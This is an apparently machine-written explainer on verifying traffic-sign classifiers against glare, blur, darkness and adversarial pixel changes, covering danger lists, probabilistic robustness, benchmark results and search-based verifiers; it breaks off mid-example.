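# Verifying that a classifier will not mistake an input for a dangerous class when its sensors are imperfect

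## What it means for one decision to be safe

A traffic-sign classifier takes a camera image and reports which sign it shows. Today it is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. The image is never a perfect copy of the scene. Low sun causes glare, rain blurs the picture, the camera views the sign from an angle, and the sign fades or collects dirt. These conditions can change what the classifier reports even though the sign still means the same thing, and a vehicle that acts on the report may then do something dangerous. Verification means establishing beforehand whether that can happen, and how often.

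Suppose a car approaches a stop sign with glare from a low sun over part of the image. A passenger can still recognise the sign easily, and the classifier may also report "stop". If it reports "no entry" instead, the car will presumably still stop. If it reports "go straight", the car may cross the junction without slowing down. Anyone defining safety for this one reading has to decide whether the difference between these two mistakes matters, and how to account for glare of unknown strength.

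### Scores, classes and margins

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023, *When to Trust AI*). The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier reports the class with the highest score. A network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of photographed signs in 43 classes, therefore produces 43 scores for each image.

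Most networks also rescale the scores with a function called softmax, which makes them positive and add up to one, like probabilities. This doesn't change their ranking, so the reported class stays the same. The rescaled scores, which people often call the network's confidence, are a poor guide to whether the classification is right. *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classified as green, with 90% confidence, after a change to a single pixel.

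We can judge safety by the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the score of another class. A margin of 3 for stop over "no entry" means that stop scores 3 points higher, and a negative margin means that "no entry" scores higher. The classifier identifies a stop sign correctly if and only if stop has a positive margin over each of the other 42 classes.

### A task without a specification

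Engineers who verify ordinary software compare a program with a specification. A sorting routine must return the same items in ascending order, and whether it always does so is a mathematical question. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "these pixels show a stop sign". Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, identify this as the main difficulty with image classification and take human judgement as the standard, so that ideally a classifier assigns the class a person would assign. They represent human perception as a function that the network approximates from a finite number of labelled examples, but people know that function's value only on the images they have labelled.

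Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from one image instead of considering all images. They choose an image x whose class is beyond dispute. The perturbation set, P(x), contains x and the altered versions of it that a person would still put in the same class. The classifier should put every image in P(x) in the same class. This is a precise claim that a program can check, and Huang and colleagues built an exhaustive search to do so.

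A guarantee is only as good as the region P(x) that someone chose for it. Kwiatkowska's (2018) lecture slides on the Oxford work, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, list changes of camera angle, snow and imperfections of the sign as things that should not alter the class, but leave open how large the region should be and how to measure distance in it. Most research uses a ball, which contains every image whose pixel values lie within some small distance of x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang accept this as a proxy for minor visual changes and ask for sets that reflect lighting or the movement of objects. Glare, for example, can wash out half a sign and greatly change the values of thousands of pixels. A small ball does not contain the resulting image, and a ball large enough to contain it may also include images that no person would recognise.

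The limits of P(x) can also come from measurement. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and contrast, and asked about 2,000 online participants whether pictures shown for a fifth of a second contained a car. They scored each alteration on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which human accuracy falls significantly. That point was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for shifts of colour. These thresholds hold for cars in one collection of photographs, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying them to other kinds of images. They therefore don't establish how much glare can cover a stop sign before people fail to recognize it, though a similar experiment with road signs could.

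### Three requirements

F(x) is the class that the classifier reports for an input x, and c is the true class. The danger list D(c) contains the classes that a sign of class c must not be mistaken for, because acting on the mistake could cause harm. For an input x with perturbation set P(x), one can require any of the following.

1. No class change: F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in P(x).
2. No dangerous class change: F(x′) is outside D(c) for every x′ in P(x).
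3. Bounded failure probability: when x′ follows a stated distribution over P(x), the probability that F(x′) falls in D(c) is at most δ.

A decision that meets requirement 1 or 2 has what verification researchers call decision safety, which means that no image in the set causes a forbidden change. The two requirements differ in which changes they forbid. Huang and colleagues forbade all changes, and much of the verification work since has done the same.

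Whether an error belongs on the danger list depends on both the true class and the reported one. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades such pairs from 0 to 2, giving 2 to a 30 limit read as an 80 limit and 0 to a pedestrian crossing read as a school crossing. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) assigns a penalty to each pair. Once the list exists, stating the requirement takes no new theory. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the general verification problem as a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, and the latter can be a set of labels, such as all those outside D(c).

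For settings without an attacker, *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed that a network should violate robustness on a random pair of nearby inputs with at most some small probability, rather than never. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a related idea in training, aiming for robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Both treat all class changes alike, whether or not they are dangerous. A separate idea is to forbid only the dangerous changes, without mentioning probability. Requirement 3 combines the two ideas.

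If no class change is possible and the classifier's original reading is not on the danger list, then no image in P(x) leads to a dangerous reading, which is requirement 2. Requirement 2 in turn implies requirement 3 for any δ, because the failure probability is then zero under every distribution over P(x). Neither converse holds. Even requirement 3 with δ = 0 does not imply requirement 2, since an image that leads to a dangerous reading can exist in P(x) and have probability zero.

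Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove the corresponding ordering for class changes in general. They give an image a worst-case value of 1 if every altered version gets the true label and 0 otherwise, and a probabilistic value equal to the share of altered versions that get the true label. The worst-case value can never exceed this share. They also show that the lowest share over all distributions, including those that put all their weight on a single image, equals the worst-case value. By the same reasoning, if the failure probability for a danger list stays below 1 under every distribution, no dangerous image exists. So requirement 3 is weaker than requirement 2 only because someone has chosen a particular distribution.

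### The stop sign in glare

An example with invented numbers makes the differences concrete. Let g be the strength of the glare, from 0 (none) to 10 (the most at which a person still recognises the sign), with every level equally likely. The image x has no glare, and P(x) contains its versions at all levels from 0 to 10. Only "no entry" and "go straight" ever compete with stop:

- margin of stop over "no entry": 3 − 0.5g
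- margin of stop over "go straight": 12.8 − 1.5g

The danger list for stop contains only "go straight". This assumes that a car that mistakes a stop sign for "no entry" halts without harming anyone, which would need its own justification on a busy road.

| Glare | Stop over "no entry" | Stop over "go straight" | Reported class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.8 | stop |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.3 | stop |
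| 7 | −0.5 | 2.3 | no entry |
| 9 | −1.5 | −0.7 | no entry |
| 10 | −2.0 | −2.2 | go straight |

The lead of "stop" over "no entry" falls to zero at g = 6. Subtracting one margin from the other gives the lead of "no entry" over "go straight", which is 9.8 − g. The classifier therefore reports "stop" below 6, "no entry" from 6 to 9.8, and "go straight" above 9.8. If all levels are equally likely, the class changes with probability 40% and changes to a dangerous one with probability 2%.

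Over the full range of glare, requirements 1 and 2 both fail, while requirement 3 holds for δ = 2% but fails for δ = 1%. If a hood over the lens keeps the glare at 9 or less, requirement 1 still fails because the class can change, but requirement 2 holds because "go straight" is never the top class. A verifier using only the older definition would then call the classifier unsafe, while one using a danger list would pass it.

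A convenient shortcut is to check only that stop outscores "go straight". This is sufficient because "go straight" then cannot have the highest score, and it requires only one linear inequality between two scores. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) writes the check of a correct class against a target class in this form, with a coefficient of 1 for the correct class, −1 for the target and 0 for every other class. The exact condition is more complicated. At each glare level, some class off the danger list must outscore every class on it, and that class may differ between levels.

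The shortcut overestimates the danger here. "Stop" ranks below "go straight" once g passes 8.53, but "no entry" ranks above both until g reaches 9.8, so the reading stays harmless up to that point. The test therefore fails on 14.7% of glare levels when only 2% are dangerous, an overestimate of more than sevenfold. With the hood fitted, it would reject a classifier that meets requirement 2, though erring on the side of caution is right for a safety check.

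*CC-Cert* (2021) uses a coarser sufficient condition. The class cannot change as long as no output moves by more than half the gap between the two highest outputs. This condition doesn't single out any competing class, so it covers requirement 1 but cannot distinguish "no entry" from "go straight".

### Whether a small probability is good enough

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, doubt that a distribution over inputs is the right tool for safety-critical uses. They argue that such uses typically call for a worst-case analysis, and that the images that fool a network often occupy a negligible part of the input space, so the probability of failure can be tiny even though failures exist. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues instead that a worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary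 for a large model in a benign environment, and that it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold.

Much of this disagreement depends on where the disturbance comes from. An attacker can search for a rare image that the classifier gets wrong and design a sticker to produce it, so the rarity of such images offers no protection. Nobody chooses glare, dirt or blur to cause a failure, so Zhao's position seems more reasonable for these, provided somebody knows their distribution.

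That condition is hard to meet. In the example, the 2% figure depends on the assumption that all glare levels are equally likely. For a commuter who drives into the sunset every evening, the realistic range might be 5 to 10. The probability of a dangerous reading would then be 4%, and the probability of any class change would be 80%. On a road where the glare level is always 10, every reading is dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out that the distribution is rarely known in practice, and that the uniform and bell-shaped distributions common in the literature are only illustrations. Imperfections can also depend on the image. Sensor noise may be greater in dark areas, for example, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. A failure probability therefore cannot be used without its distribution. Even 2% is not small, because if all glare levels were equally likely at each approach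 to a stop sign, the car would get a dangerous reading about once in fifty approaches.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The failure probability in requirement 3 is taken over sensor imperfections, such as varying glare, with the network held fixed. Zhao interprets it as the long-run share of independent alterations to the image that produce the outcome in question. *PROVEN* (2018) computes lower and upper bounds on the same kind of probability, namely that a margin stays positive for a random input.

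A different probability arises when the weights themselves are uncertain. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, because the training data may not determine them precisely. Drawing one set of weights from this distribution gives an ordinary network. Cardelli and colleagues study the probability that a network drawn this way changes its classification for at least one input in the perturbation set. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of safety as the probability of drawing safe weights, which are those that give an acceptable output for every input in the region. In both cases, the probability is over which network is drawn, and each network is judged by its worst case over the inputs.

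The two probabilities can differ greatly. If every draw of weights produced the classifier from the glare example, the probability of a dangerous reading over random glare would be 2%, but the probability of drawing a network that gives a dangerous reading at some glare level would be 100%. Researchers call both "probabilistic robustness", so readers can't tell from the name alone which one a paper reports.

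The confidence level is something else again. It belongs to a sampling procedure, and it is the share of repetitions in which the procedure would give a true bound. Cardelli and colleagues could not calculate their probability over weights exactly, so they estimated it from random draws, and they chose settings that put the estimate within 0.075 of the true value in at least 92.5% of repetitions. A standard formula then asks for 292 draws, and fewer suffice when the true value is close to 0 or 1. Their results thus carry a probability over weights and, on top of it, a confidence level for the estimate of that probability. (On a two-class part of GTSRB they tested each drawn network with known attacks and not with a proof, and an attack can miss a failure that exists.)

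Someone who classified the stop sign at 292 random glare levels could make the same kind of statement about the 2%. With that tolerance, an estimate of 9% would still count as accurate. More samples would narrow the tolerance or raise the confidence level, but only a better classifier or less glare would reduce the 2% itself.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Requirement 1 compares the classifier's output for each altered version of x with its output for x, so it holds even if both are wrong, as long as they match. The definition that Huang and colleagues use has this property. So does Zhao's measure, which is the probability that the output for the altered image equals the output for x. A network that outputs "go straight" for a stop sign under all conditions gets a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues compare with the true label instead, so a consistently wrong output fails. Kwiatkowska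 and Zhang use both conventions. They define local robustness against the true label, and the maximal safe radius, the largest distance within which the class does not change, against the network's own output.

Hu and colleagues turn the distinction into two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires accuracy on altered images to be no lower than on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the classifier to keep its original answers, right or wrong, at least as reliably as it does when the images are altered very slightly. They illustrate this with ResNet50, a widely used image network, on three photographs and six versions of them with changed brightness. The network classified one third of the originals and one third of the altered versions correctly, so it preserved correctness despite being wrong two times out of three. It kept its original answer on five of the six altered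 versions, compared with all three of the very slightly altered ones, so it failed to preserve predictions. Prediction-preservation has the practical advantage of needing no human labels.

Requirement 2 refers to the true class, so it catches a dangerous reading of x as long as somebody supplies the right label, which is possible in a laboratory. On the road, the car has only a camera image that already contains the glare, so the classifier's own reading has to stand in for the true class. Suppose the image has a glare level of 9.9, the check covers levels from 9.85 to 9.95, and the classifier reads all of them as "go straight". The reading is stable but wrong, and the check would use the danger list for "go straight" signs instead of the list for the true class.

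The perturbation set can itself be incomplete. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) considers the case in which a trained component decides which images a proof has to cover. With some probability, this component leaves out an image that belongs in the set. The proof remains valid for the images it covers but guarantees nothing about the omitted one.

A guarantee for x also covers only the images in P(x). Ten metres further on, the sign is larger, the angle has changed and the sun reflects off a different part of it. If that view is outside P(x), it is a new input with its own perturbation set and needs its own check. Huang and colleagues state that they deal with safety at one specific point and leave aside how likely different inputs are. Researchers who want a figure for the whole classifier usually average over inputs. Zhao describes one such measure,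 the expected robustness of an image drawn from the input distribution. Such an average can be high even if the classifier fails on the stop sign at one particular junction every evening.

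## Misreadings observed on roads and in degraded images

In the glare example, the margins were known at every level of glare. For a real classifier, most of what we know about misreadings comes from running it on photographs or video and counting the wrong answers. Researchers have done this extensively for darkness and for small, distant signs, and less extensively for rain. They have much less data on glare, viewing angle and wear, and they seldom report which wrong sign the classifier chose.

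### Darkness

At night a camera collects less light, so random sensor noise makes up a larger share of each pixel value. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Road signs are less affected because their retroreflective surface sends light from the headlights back towards the car. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses road images from more than 60 countries, notes that signs therefore stand out against a dark background. It adds that cars drive more slowly at night on average, which gives the camera more frames of each sign.

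*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) used differences in brightness that already existed in GTSRB to train networks to cope with changes in brightness. The researchers sorted the photographs into groups of low, medium and high brightness, with thresholds they say they chose "somewhat subjectively". A dark photograph in GTSRB may show a sign in shade, so the groups represent differences in brightness more than night driving.

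For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) collected 11,016 images in six Indian districts with a cheap action camera and several smartphones. About 10,000 show night scenes, and 6,004 of those contain signs. The collection, INTSD, has 41 classes. To measure the effect of darkness, they took eight classes that also occur in an existing daytime collection, trained three networks on different mixtures of images, and tested them on signs cropped from the night images.

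| Training images | Accuracy at night, three networks |
|---|---|
| Day only | 72%, 72% and 84% |
| Day plus an equal number of night images | 93%, 94% and 89% |
| Night only | 96%, 97% and 93% |

A classifier trained only on daytime images misread between one in six and more than one in four signs at night. The daytime images came from different cameras and roads than the night images, so darkness may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. But the gap shrinks a great deal when night images are added to the training set, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the training data rather than from a lack of information in the images.

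Finding the signs was harder than reading them. One of the networks, YOLO-TS, also had to locate signs in the full image, which Mishra and Lone scored from 0 to 100 using a standard measure that penalises missed signs and false alarms. YOLO-TS scored 5 after training on daytime images and 92 after training on the mixture.

### Glare

Glare adds light that does not come from the sign. Some of it scatters inside the lens and brightens the dark parts of the image, which lowers contrast. Where the light exceeds what the sensor can record, the pixels stay at their maximum value and later processing cannot recover the detail.

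GLARE, a 2023 collection of road images with sun glare, contains signs in 41 classes. It distinguishes isolated sun, sun among bright clouds, glare diffused by cloud, and glare that arises in the camera. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-image collections, found that the glare in GLARE's images is mostly in the sky rather than on the signs. A good score on GLARE therefore shows that a system can read a sign when the sun is in view, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can read a stop sign with glare across its face.

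INTSD includes light and moderate glare, but Mishra and Lone discarded frames with glare or blur so severe that no sign was discernible, which is defensible if the aim is to test images that a person can still read. They also gave the label "unknown" to signs that they could not assign to a class because of glare, blur, small size or obstruction. These signs make up 1,773 of the 14,044 labelled objects, and "unknown" counts as the correct answer for each. The accuracy on INTSD therefore partly measures whether a network recognises that a sign is illegible, which is useful in a car but different from reading a legible sign correctly.

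### Blur and distance

Blur mixes the value of each pixel with those of its neighbours. An unfocused lens does this in all directions, while movement does it along a line. Thin strokes disappear first, and a 30 limit differs from an 80 limit by only a few of them. Distance has a similar effect because a far-off sign covers few pixels, so the image contains little detail.

The largest measurement concerns distance. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged public collections from around the world into one called TS-1M, with 1,267,558 images in 454 classes. They trained 19 networks on it and tested them on 233,611 other images. They also reported results for a "low-clarity" subset of signs that measured less than 30 by 30 pixels in the original picture.

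| Network | Errors, all test images | Errors, signs under 30 × 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| ResNet50, a common image network | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 8.4% | 16.7% |

Of the 19, CLIP had the lowest error rate on both sets and MAE the highest. All 19 did worse on small signs, so the effect doesn't depend on one design. The subset's name is misleading, because a small sign can be sharp and a large one can be smeared or washed out by glare. These figures therefore don't measure the error rate in rain or low sun. The full test set doesn't represent clear conditions either, since it includes signs photographed in rain, in fog and at night, along with artificially altered copies.

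### Angle, dirt and wear

A round sign seen at an angle looks like an ellipse. At 60 degrees from head-on it appears half as wide, so each digit loses half its horizontal detail. A tilted camera or a bent post rotates the symbol, which matters most for arrows. Dirt, snow and leaves cover parts of the sign, and sunlight fades its colours. A worn surface can also reflect less light from headlights, so a sign that looks acceptable by day is dim at night.

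*A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes a system for inspecting signs. Its list of defects ranges from small dents and crooked frames to signs that look melted, with separate entries for surface glare, water droplets, branches and poles. The researchers assembled 706 images of damaged signs by photographing 89, taking 317 from a public collection and creating 300 by artificially altering images. Even a project devoted to damaged signs had only about 400 real examples, and its purpose was to recognise damage rather than to test how a classifier reads damaged signs.

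In INTSD, Mishra and Lone put signs that are broken, rusted, vandalised or covered with leaflets into a separate class called "tampered". The correct label for a stop sign half covered in rust is therefore "tampered", not "stop", so a high score on such signs doesn't show how often a network would mistake a rusty stop sign for something else. The main results for INTSD and TS-1M also don't report accuracy by viewing angle. These benchmarks therefore describe the problems of angle, dirt and wear but don't provide a misreading rate for them.

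### Several imperfections together

On a wet evening, a sign can be dark, blurred and partly covered by reflections at once. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) examines such combinations on five tasks, including classifying the 12,630 test images of the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. For the signs, it combines darkening, blur, overexposure and video compression errors, each either absent or at one of five strengths, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. For each combination, it counts how many images the network still classifies correctly.

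The combined effect of several imperfections on a real network is not reliably the product of their separate effects, as it would be if they acted independently. In an example from Arif and colleagues, three alterations leave 90%, 80% and 70% of answers correct when applied singly, so multiplying predicts 50.4% for all three together. In all five tasks, accuracy fell further as more alterations were combined, and it also varied more from one combination to the next. The researchers then trained a second program on the results for single alterations and pairs, and it predicted the average accuracy for groups of larger combinations with an error of less than 7%.

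Some of the worst scores may underrate the classifier, because an error on a picture that nobody could read does not violate the safety requirement. Arif and colleagues show altered pictures that have the same realism score, though a person can identify only some of them.

The opposite problem, missing a dangerous error, is more serious for safety. A test at fixed strengths provides no information about the strengths between or beyond them. The classifier in the earlier example reads the stop sign as "go straight" only when the glare exceeds 9.8, so testing it at every whole number from 0 to 9 would reveal several harmless errors but no dangerous one.

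### Video from a moving car

Most of these figures come from single pictures, many of them selected, whereas a car has to deal with every frame. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a complete sign reader on a computer small enough to fit on a dashboard. One network finds the signs, a second assigns each to one of 41 classes, and a tracker links views of the same sign across frames. They labelled the signs by hand in 50,732 frames from four videos, three of which were the original recordings behind INTSD.

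| Video | Labelled views of signs | Average area of a sign, in pixels | Found and read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city streets at night | 53,231 | 13,232 | 75.3% |
| Rain | 6,168 | 13,199 | 68.6% |
| Country road without street lights | 1,127 | 4,684 | 62.1% |
| Unfamiliar signs | 2,181 | 5,499 | 37.1% |

The last column counts missed signs as errors, so it is not a rate of class changes. Mishra and colleagues attribute most of the loss on the unlit road to missed signs. When the system did find a sign there, the headlights usually lit it well enough for the second network to read it. In one frame, the system correctly read a left-curve sign with 92% confidence while an oncoming car's headlights shone into the camera. This shows that the system can cope with such glare, but one frame does not show how often it does.

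The differences in the table can't be attributed to rain or darkness alone, because the videos show different roads with different signs, and the signs on the unlit road were much smaller in the picture. The samples are also smaller than they look. A sign that stays in view for two or three seconds appears in 60 to 90 frames at the usual 30 frames per second, so the 1,127 views on the unlit road may come from fewer than 20 separate signs. The city figure may make the system look better than it is, because Mishra and colleagues chose the system's settings on that video and trained its networks on INTSD images, some of which may come from the same stretch of road.

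Three older systems did markedly worse on the city video than on the still images of INTSD. The accuracy of YOLO-TS, for example, fell from 89.7% to 72.9%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that still-image benchmarks overstate performance on the road. This is plausible, because the video includes the badly blurred and glare-affected frames that the still collection left out. The size of the overstatement is less certain, because scoring may account for part of the drop if the still-image figures leave out missed signs.

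### Confident mistakes and how they persist

Comparing several views of a sign before acting can help a car read it correctly. The system from *Beyond Benchmarks* keeps the last five readings of each sign and settles on a class once that class appears at least three times with an average confidence above 60%. With this rule, the system correctly found and read 75.3% of the sign views in the city video, compared with 64.8% when it classified each frame separately.

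The rule works against random errors, such as one blurred frame among four good ones. If the same glare or misleading shape affects every frame, the wrong class wins the vote. Mishra and colleagues describe a large, decorative blue board at the roadside that the system took for a direction sign with 89% confidence. That is well above the threshold, so the system would settle on the wrong answer. To replace it, another class would have to appear three times in five readings with an average confidence more than five points higher, in this case above 94%.

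The same system sometimes correctly withheld a classification. In the rain video, water drops on the lens spread a car's brake light into a red disc that resembled a stop or speed limit sign. The first network detected a sign there, but the second labelled it "unknown". Mishra and colleagues nevertheless say the main weakness in the fourth video was that the system confidently misread unfamiliar signs. A designer who relies on low confidence as a warning would miss these cases.

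### Which wrong sign the classifier reports

If a classifier is 90% accurate, all of its errors could be dangerous, or none of them. Distinguishing these cases requires a confusion matrix, a table that shows for each true class how often the classifier reported each of the others. The three sign benchmarks mainly report averages, which cover how often the answer was right and, for a typical class, how many of its signs the network recognised and how many reports of that class were correct. Arif and colleagues count only correct answers. None of these figures show whether a "stop" sign was misread as "no entry" or as "go straight".

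*Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about traffic scenes, and reports the wrong answers it gave in two night scenes. Asked about a distant traffic light in poor light, the model wrongly answered "Green". Asked about a round sign above the road, smeared by motion and street-lamp glare, it wrongly answered "No restriction". Either error could lead a car to proceed when it shouldn't. These examples show that dangerous misreadings occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

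How alike two signs look is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is to confuse them. Mishra and Lone name "pedestrian crossing" and "school ahead" as signs that are easy to confuse at night, and *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* grades a very similar confusion as harmless. Mishra and Lone also mention that "parking" and "no parking" differ only in a small detail, but these two signs have opposite meanings.

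Publishing the full confusion matrix would help, but it would not establish the rate of each dangerous error. With 454 classes, there are 454 × 453 = 205,662 ways to mistake one sign for another, and TS-1M has 233,611 test images, little more than one for each. Some classes have fewer than 40 test images. ResNet50's error rate on those classes was 16.2%, compared with 7.4% overall, so it misreads signs more often in the classes with the least test data. An empty cell in the matrix may only mean that too few images were tested, and bounding the rate of a rare error takes many images.

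### Road trials and incidents

Road trials have so far provided little evidence about accuracy. Mishra and colleagues drove their system for 55 minutes over 26 km, during which it made 10,371 recognition decisions. They report the system's speed and temperature but not how many decisions were right. Zhao and colleagues drove an automated test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads and placed 34 signs on a map to show that recognition and mapping work together. They do not report accuracy either. Even reading all 34 signs correctly would have been weak evidence, since a classifier that misreads one sign in twenty has about a one-in-six chance of doing so.

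Incidents with vehicles in regular use are useful evidence because nobody arranged the conditions. Arif and colleagues refer to self-driving cars that failed to identify lane markings in poor weather, which contributed to accidents. These were perception failures on real roads, but the software missed markings rather than mistaking one sign for another.

When an automated car runs a red light or stop sign, or passes a stopped school bus, the cause is often hard to establish. The software may have missed the signal, misread it, kept an outdated reading, or read everything correctly and then planned the wrong manoeuvre. Only a misreading is a dangerous class change, but the car's path can look the same in all four cases. An official finding that the car broke the rule therefore does not establish the cause unless investigators also have the camera images, the class reported for each frame and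 the planned manoeuvre.

For each sign in each frame, the system from *Beyond Benchmarks* records the position, the confidence of both networks and the class chosen by a vote across frames. A reader could tell from this log whether the system found a stop sign and how it finally classified it. Because the saved class is the one chosen after voting, the reader could not tell directly whether the classifier misread that frame or the voting rule carried over an earlier mistake.

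## Proofs and counterexamples for a single image

A benchmark covers only the images collected for it, and a test at fixed strengths of glare can miss a failure that lies between them. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the classifier assigns any image in the perturbation set P(x) to a forbidden class. It may find such an image, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. If it runs out of time first, the question remains undecided.

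A verifier cannot classify every image in P(x) individually. An image of a sign reduced to 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, P(x) contains 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. The verifier therefore has to draw conclusions about very many images from comparatively few calculations.

### Searching in steps

Huang and colleagues tried to do this with a tool called DLV. The user chooses a region around x and a set of small changes, called manipulations, such as raising or lowering a few values by a fixed amount. DLV applies one manipulation after another, branching wherever it has a choice, until it leaves the region, and it checks the class after each step. If these paths cover the region and the class never changes along them, DLV reports the decision as safe.

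The class could still change and change back within a single step. Huang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the manipulations are minimal, which means that any class that occurs within a step also occurs at one of its ends. Under this assumption, they prove that the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Steps of one should satisfy the assumption for digital images, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the number of cases to search then has 1,466 digits, which Huang and colleagues call impractical.

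DLV therefore starts with larger steps and refines them layer by layer. It carries the region over to the next layer, chooses manipulations there that break each earlier step into smaller ones, and searches again. In one demonstration, a small network separates the points above a curve from those below it. The region extends 1.0 in each direction from (3.59, 1.11). DLV checked the centre and eight points around it and found no class change, so it passed the region at this layer, although the region does contain one. DLV found the change when it searched the next layer, varying two of that layer's 20 neurons.

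The example shows how much the guarantee depends on step size. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm in theory that their manipulations are minimal, and DLV saves time by accepting refinements that are only approximately fine enough. A "safe" result from DLV on a large network therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem does.

A limit on how fast the scores can change would let us rule out mistakes between the tested steps. In the earlier glare example, the margin of "stop" over "go straight" is 0.8 at a glare of 8 and falls by 1.5 for each unit of glare. Levels from 7.5 to 8.5 are at most half a unit away, so their margins differ from 0.8 by at most 0.75 and stay positive. One test therefore covers the whole interval, provided that someone has established the figure of 1.5.

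Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, base a guarantee on this idea. The step they permit depends on how fast the network's confidence can change and on the smallest change in confidence that accompanies a change of class. They suggest either computing the second quantity with a separate proof or estimating it from training and test images, which makes the guarantee only as reliable as the estimate.

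### Misread signs

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a network trained on GTSRB, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They let it alter up to 1,000 values in the first hidden layer and then worked back to an input image that would produce the altered values.

The network classified a stop sign correctly with a confidence of 1.0. After about 20 minutes, DLV found an altered version that the network classified as a 30 speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.79. DLV took only seconds to alter an 80 speed limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 limit, with a confidence of 0.99. It also altered a "go right" sign so that the network classified it as "go straight".

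Most danger lists would include the first and third of these changes, since the car would drive past a stop sign in one case and leave the prescribed route in the other. The change from 80 to 30 would make the car slow down, which is dangerous mainly if somebody is close behind. DLV searched for any class change, so it did not distinguish between these cases.

All three results are counterexamples. Each shows that the network's decision about one image is unsafe for the given set of perturbations. None of them proves that a decision is safe or shows how often such images occur on a road.

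When a search finds no class change, the result is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed one. On 500 images of handwritten digits, DLV followed a single path per image and found a class change for 52% of them when it could alter up to 75 values in the first hidden layer, and for 98% when it could alter up to 450. The first search therefore found nothing for nearly half of the images only because it could alter too few values.

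The same caution applies to a street sign that DLV reported as safe in a much larger network. The search covered changes to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in the second layer. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of features the search varies, and Huang and colleagues describe it as prohibitive for larger images.

### A red light read as green

In practice, Wicker and colleagues searched for failures quickly rather than exhaustively. Their method needs no access to the network's weights. It uses a standard image-processing algorithm to pick out prominent features, such as edges and bright spots, and changes pixels near them. A tree search then concentrates on the changes that have worked best so far. In the version they tested, each change sets one pixel to an extreme value.

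The search was tested on the network that won a competition run by Nexar, a dashboard camera company. The network classifies photographs as showing a red light, a green light or no light, and was right more than 90% of the time. Its input has 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 values in all. On 1,000 photographs, the search changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 values, and took about 0.3 seconds per photograph.

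A second search tried only to make the network answer "green". Wicker and colleagues left out about half of the 1,000 photographs because the network already gave that answer. The search changed the answer to "green" for all of the remaining 500, altering an average of 3.23 colour values. Each pixel has three such values, so this is little more than one pixel if all three change. The 500 were not all red lights, because the network could also answer that there was no light.

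The photograph of a red light mentioned earlier comes from this study. Wicker and colleagues show three more red lights that the classifier labelled green after one pixel was changed, with confidences of 68%, 78% and 95%. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a very similar test in which changing a single pixel was also enough.

This search targeted a dangerous class change, years before most verification work distinguished such changes from others. It shows that changing one pixel can make a classifier with good average accuracy give a potentially fatal answer. It is uncertain how far this result applies to other classifiers, since the network was small, with three convolutional layers. Wicker and colleagues also note that a real vehicle would use other sensors as well before acting.

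### Bounding a whole region at once

Most leading verifiers today compute limits on the network's values that hold for all images in the region, rather than stepping through it. This technique is called bound propagation. When the limits are too loose to decide the case, the verifiers divide it into smaller cases, which is called branch and bound.

Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values of a stop sign, each between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons:

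- neuron 1: a = max(0, u + v)
- neuron 2: b = max(0, u − v)

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives these margins:

- margin of stop over "go straight": 2.5 − a − b
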